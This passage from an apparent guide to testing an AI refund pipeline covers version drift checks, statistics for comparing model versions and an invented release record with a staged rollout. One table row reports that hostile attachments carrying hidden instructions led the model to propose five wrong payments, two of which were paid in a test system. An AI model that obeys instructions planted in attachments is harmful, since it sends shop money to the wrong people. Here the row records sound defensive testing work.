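
Each change should also trigger a small set of complete runs, in case the map is missing a connection. A new parser is the cheapest change to test, because the shop can feed it thousands of saved replies without calling the model.

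The shop can keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it. To detect changes it didn't make, the shop can save a copy of every tool description and compare it with the current one each day. It can also run the same 50 requests every week and look for new kinds of failure.

A small difference in failures between two versions can be due to chance. Suppose the old model gets 6 of 300 saved requests wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong, having fixed two of the old failures and introduced eight. The useful evidence is in those ten requests, where the two models differ. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the overall comparison is inconclusive. Staff should still read the eight new failures, since even one payment to the wrong account would be reason enough to delay the update.

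### A release record for the refund pipeline

The record below is invented. In earlier tests, the shop had found problems with attachments, opened items and requests that mentioned past refunds. It excluded all three from the proposed release, then drew a fresh sample of 300 requests. Removing the failures from the old sample would have proved nothing, because it would have guaranteed a clean result.

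| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Version | Fixed model version, prompt set 14, parser 6, refund policy 9, saved tool descriptions |
| Proposed scope | Damaged items up to £50, messages in English, no attachments, no mention of past refunds |
| Complete runs | 300 random past requests within the scope, all read by staff: no wrong payments, 4 replies with an unsupported statement |
| Repeated runs | 40 difficult cases, three runs each: 36 succeeded every time, and the other 4 mentioned past refunds |
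| Hidden instructions | 60 hostile attachments, all of which reached the model: 5 wrong payments proposed, 3 blocked by code, 2 paid in the test system |
| Code checks | All 25 tests passed, including simultaneous requests for one item |
| Hand-overs | 20 pairs of messages with one deciding fact changed: 19 pairs gave different records, and the other concerned an opened box |
| Model judge | Caught 34 of 40 planted errors, so it may hold payments but not approve them |
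| Standards | AISVS Level 2, plus the shop's own requirements on assumptions and drift |
| Decision | Limited release for 500 requests, with at most 40 requests and £2,000 in refunds a day |
| Conditions | Fixed emails with no text from the model; staff compare every payment with the customer's message the same day; all other requests go to staff |
| Stop rule | Pause after the second wrong payment, or at once if money goes to the wrong account |
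| Signatures | Lead developer, customer service, security, finance, independent tester, refunds manager |
| Expiry | After 500 requests, after any change that reopens a check, or after six months |

The refunds manager refused a full release because, on the current evidence, the failure rate could be as high as about 1%. Over 10,000 requests, that could cost the shop £6,000. Over 500 requests, it could mean about five wrong payments, or £300, which the manager was willing to risk to learn more.

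Attachments remain excluded because two false damage claims led to payments within the shop's limits, which the code checks couldn't stop. Returns of unused items remain excluded because one pair of messages showed that the record can still omit that a box was opened. Fixed emails are used because 4 of the 300 replies contained an unsupported statement, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such replies at about 3%.

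If the true rate of wrong payments is 1%, the stop rule will pause the release before the end about 96% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, the rule will still pause it about 9% of the time. The manager accepted those pauses in order to stop a bad release early.

If staff find no wrong payments in the 500 live requests and nothing has changed, the shop can add those requests to the 300 tests. The upper bound then falls to about 0.4%, which would justify a higher daily limit for the same kinds of request. Attachments and opened items would still need separate tests.
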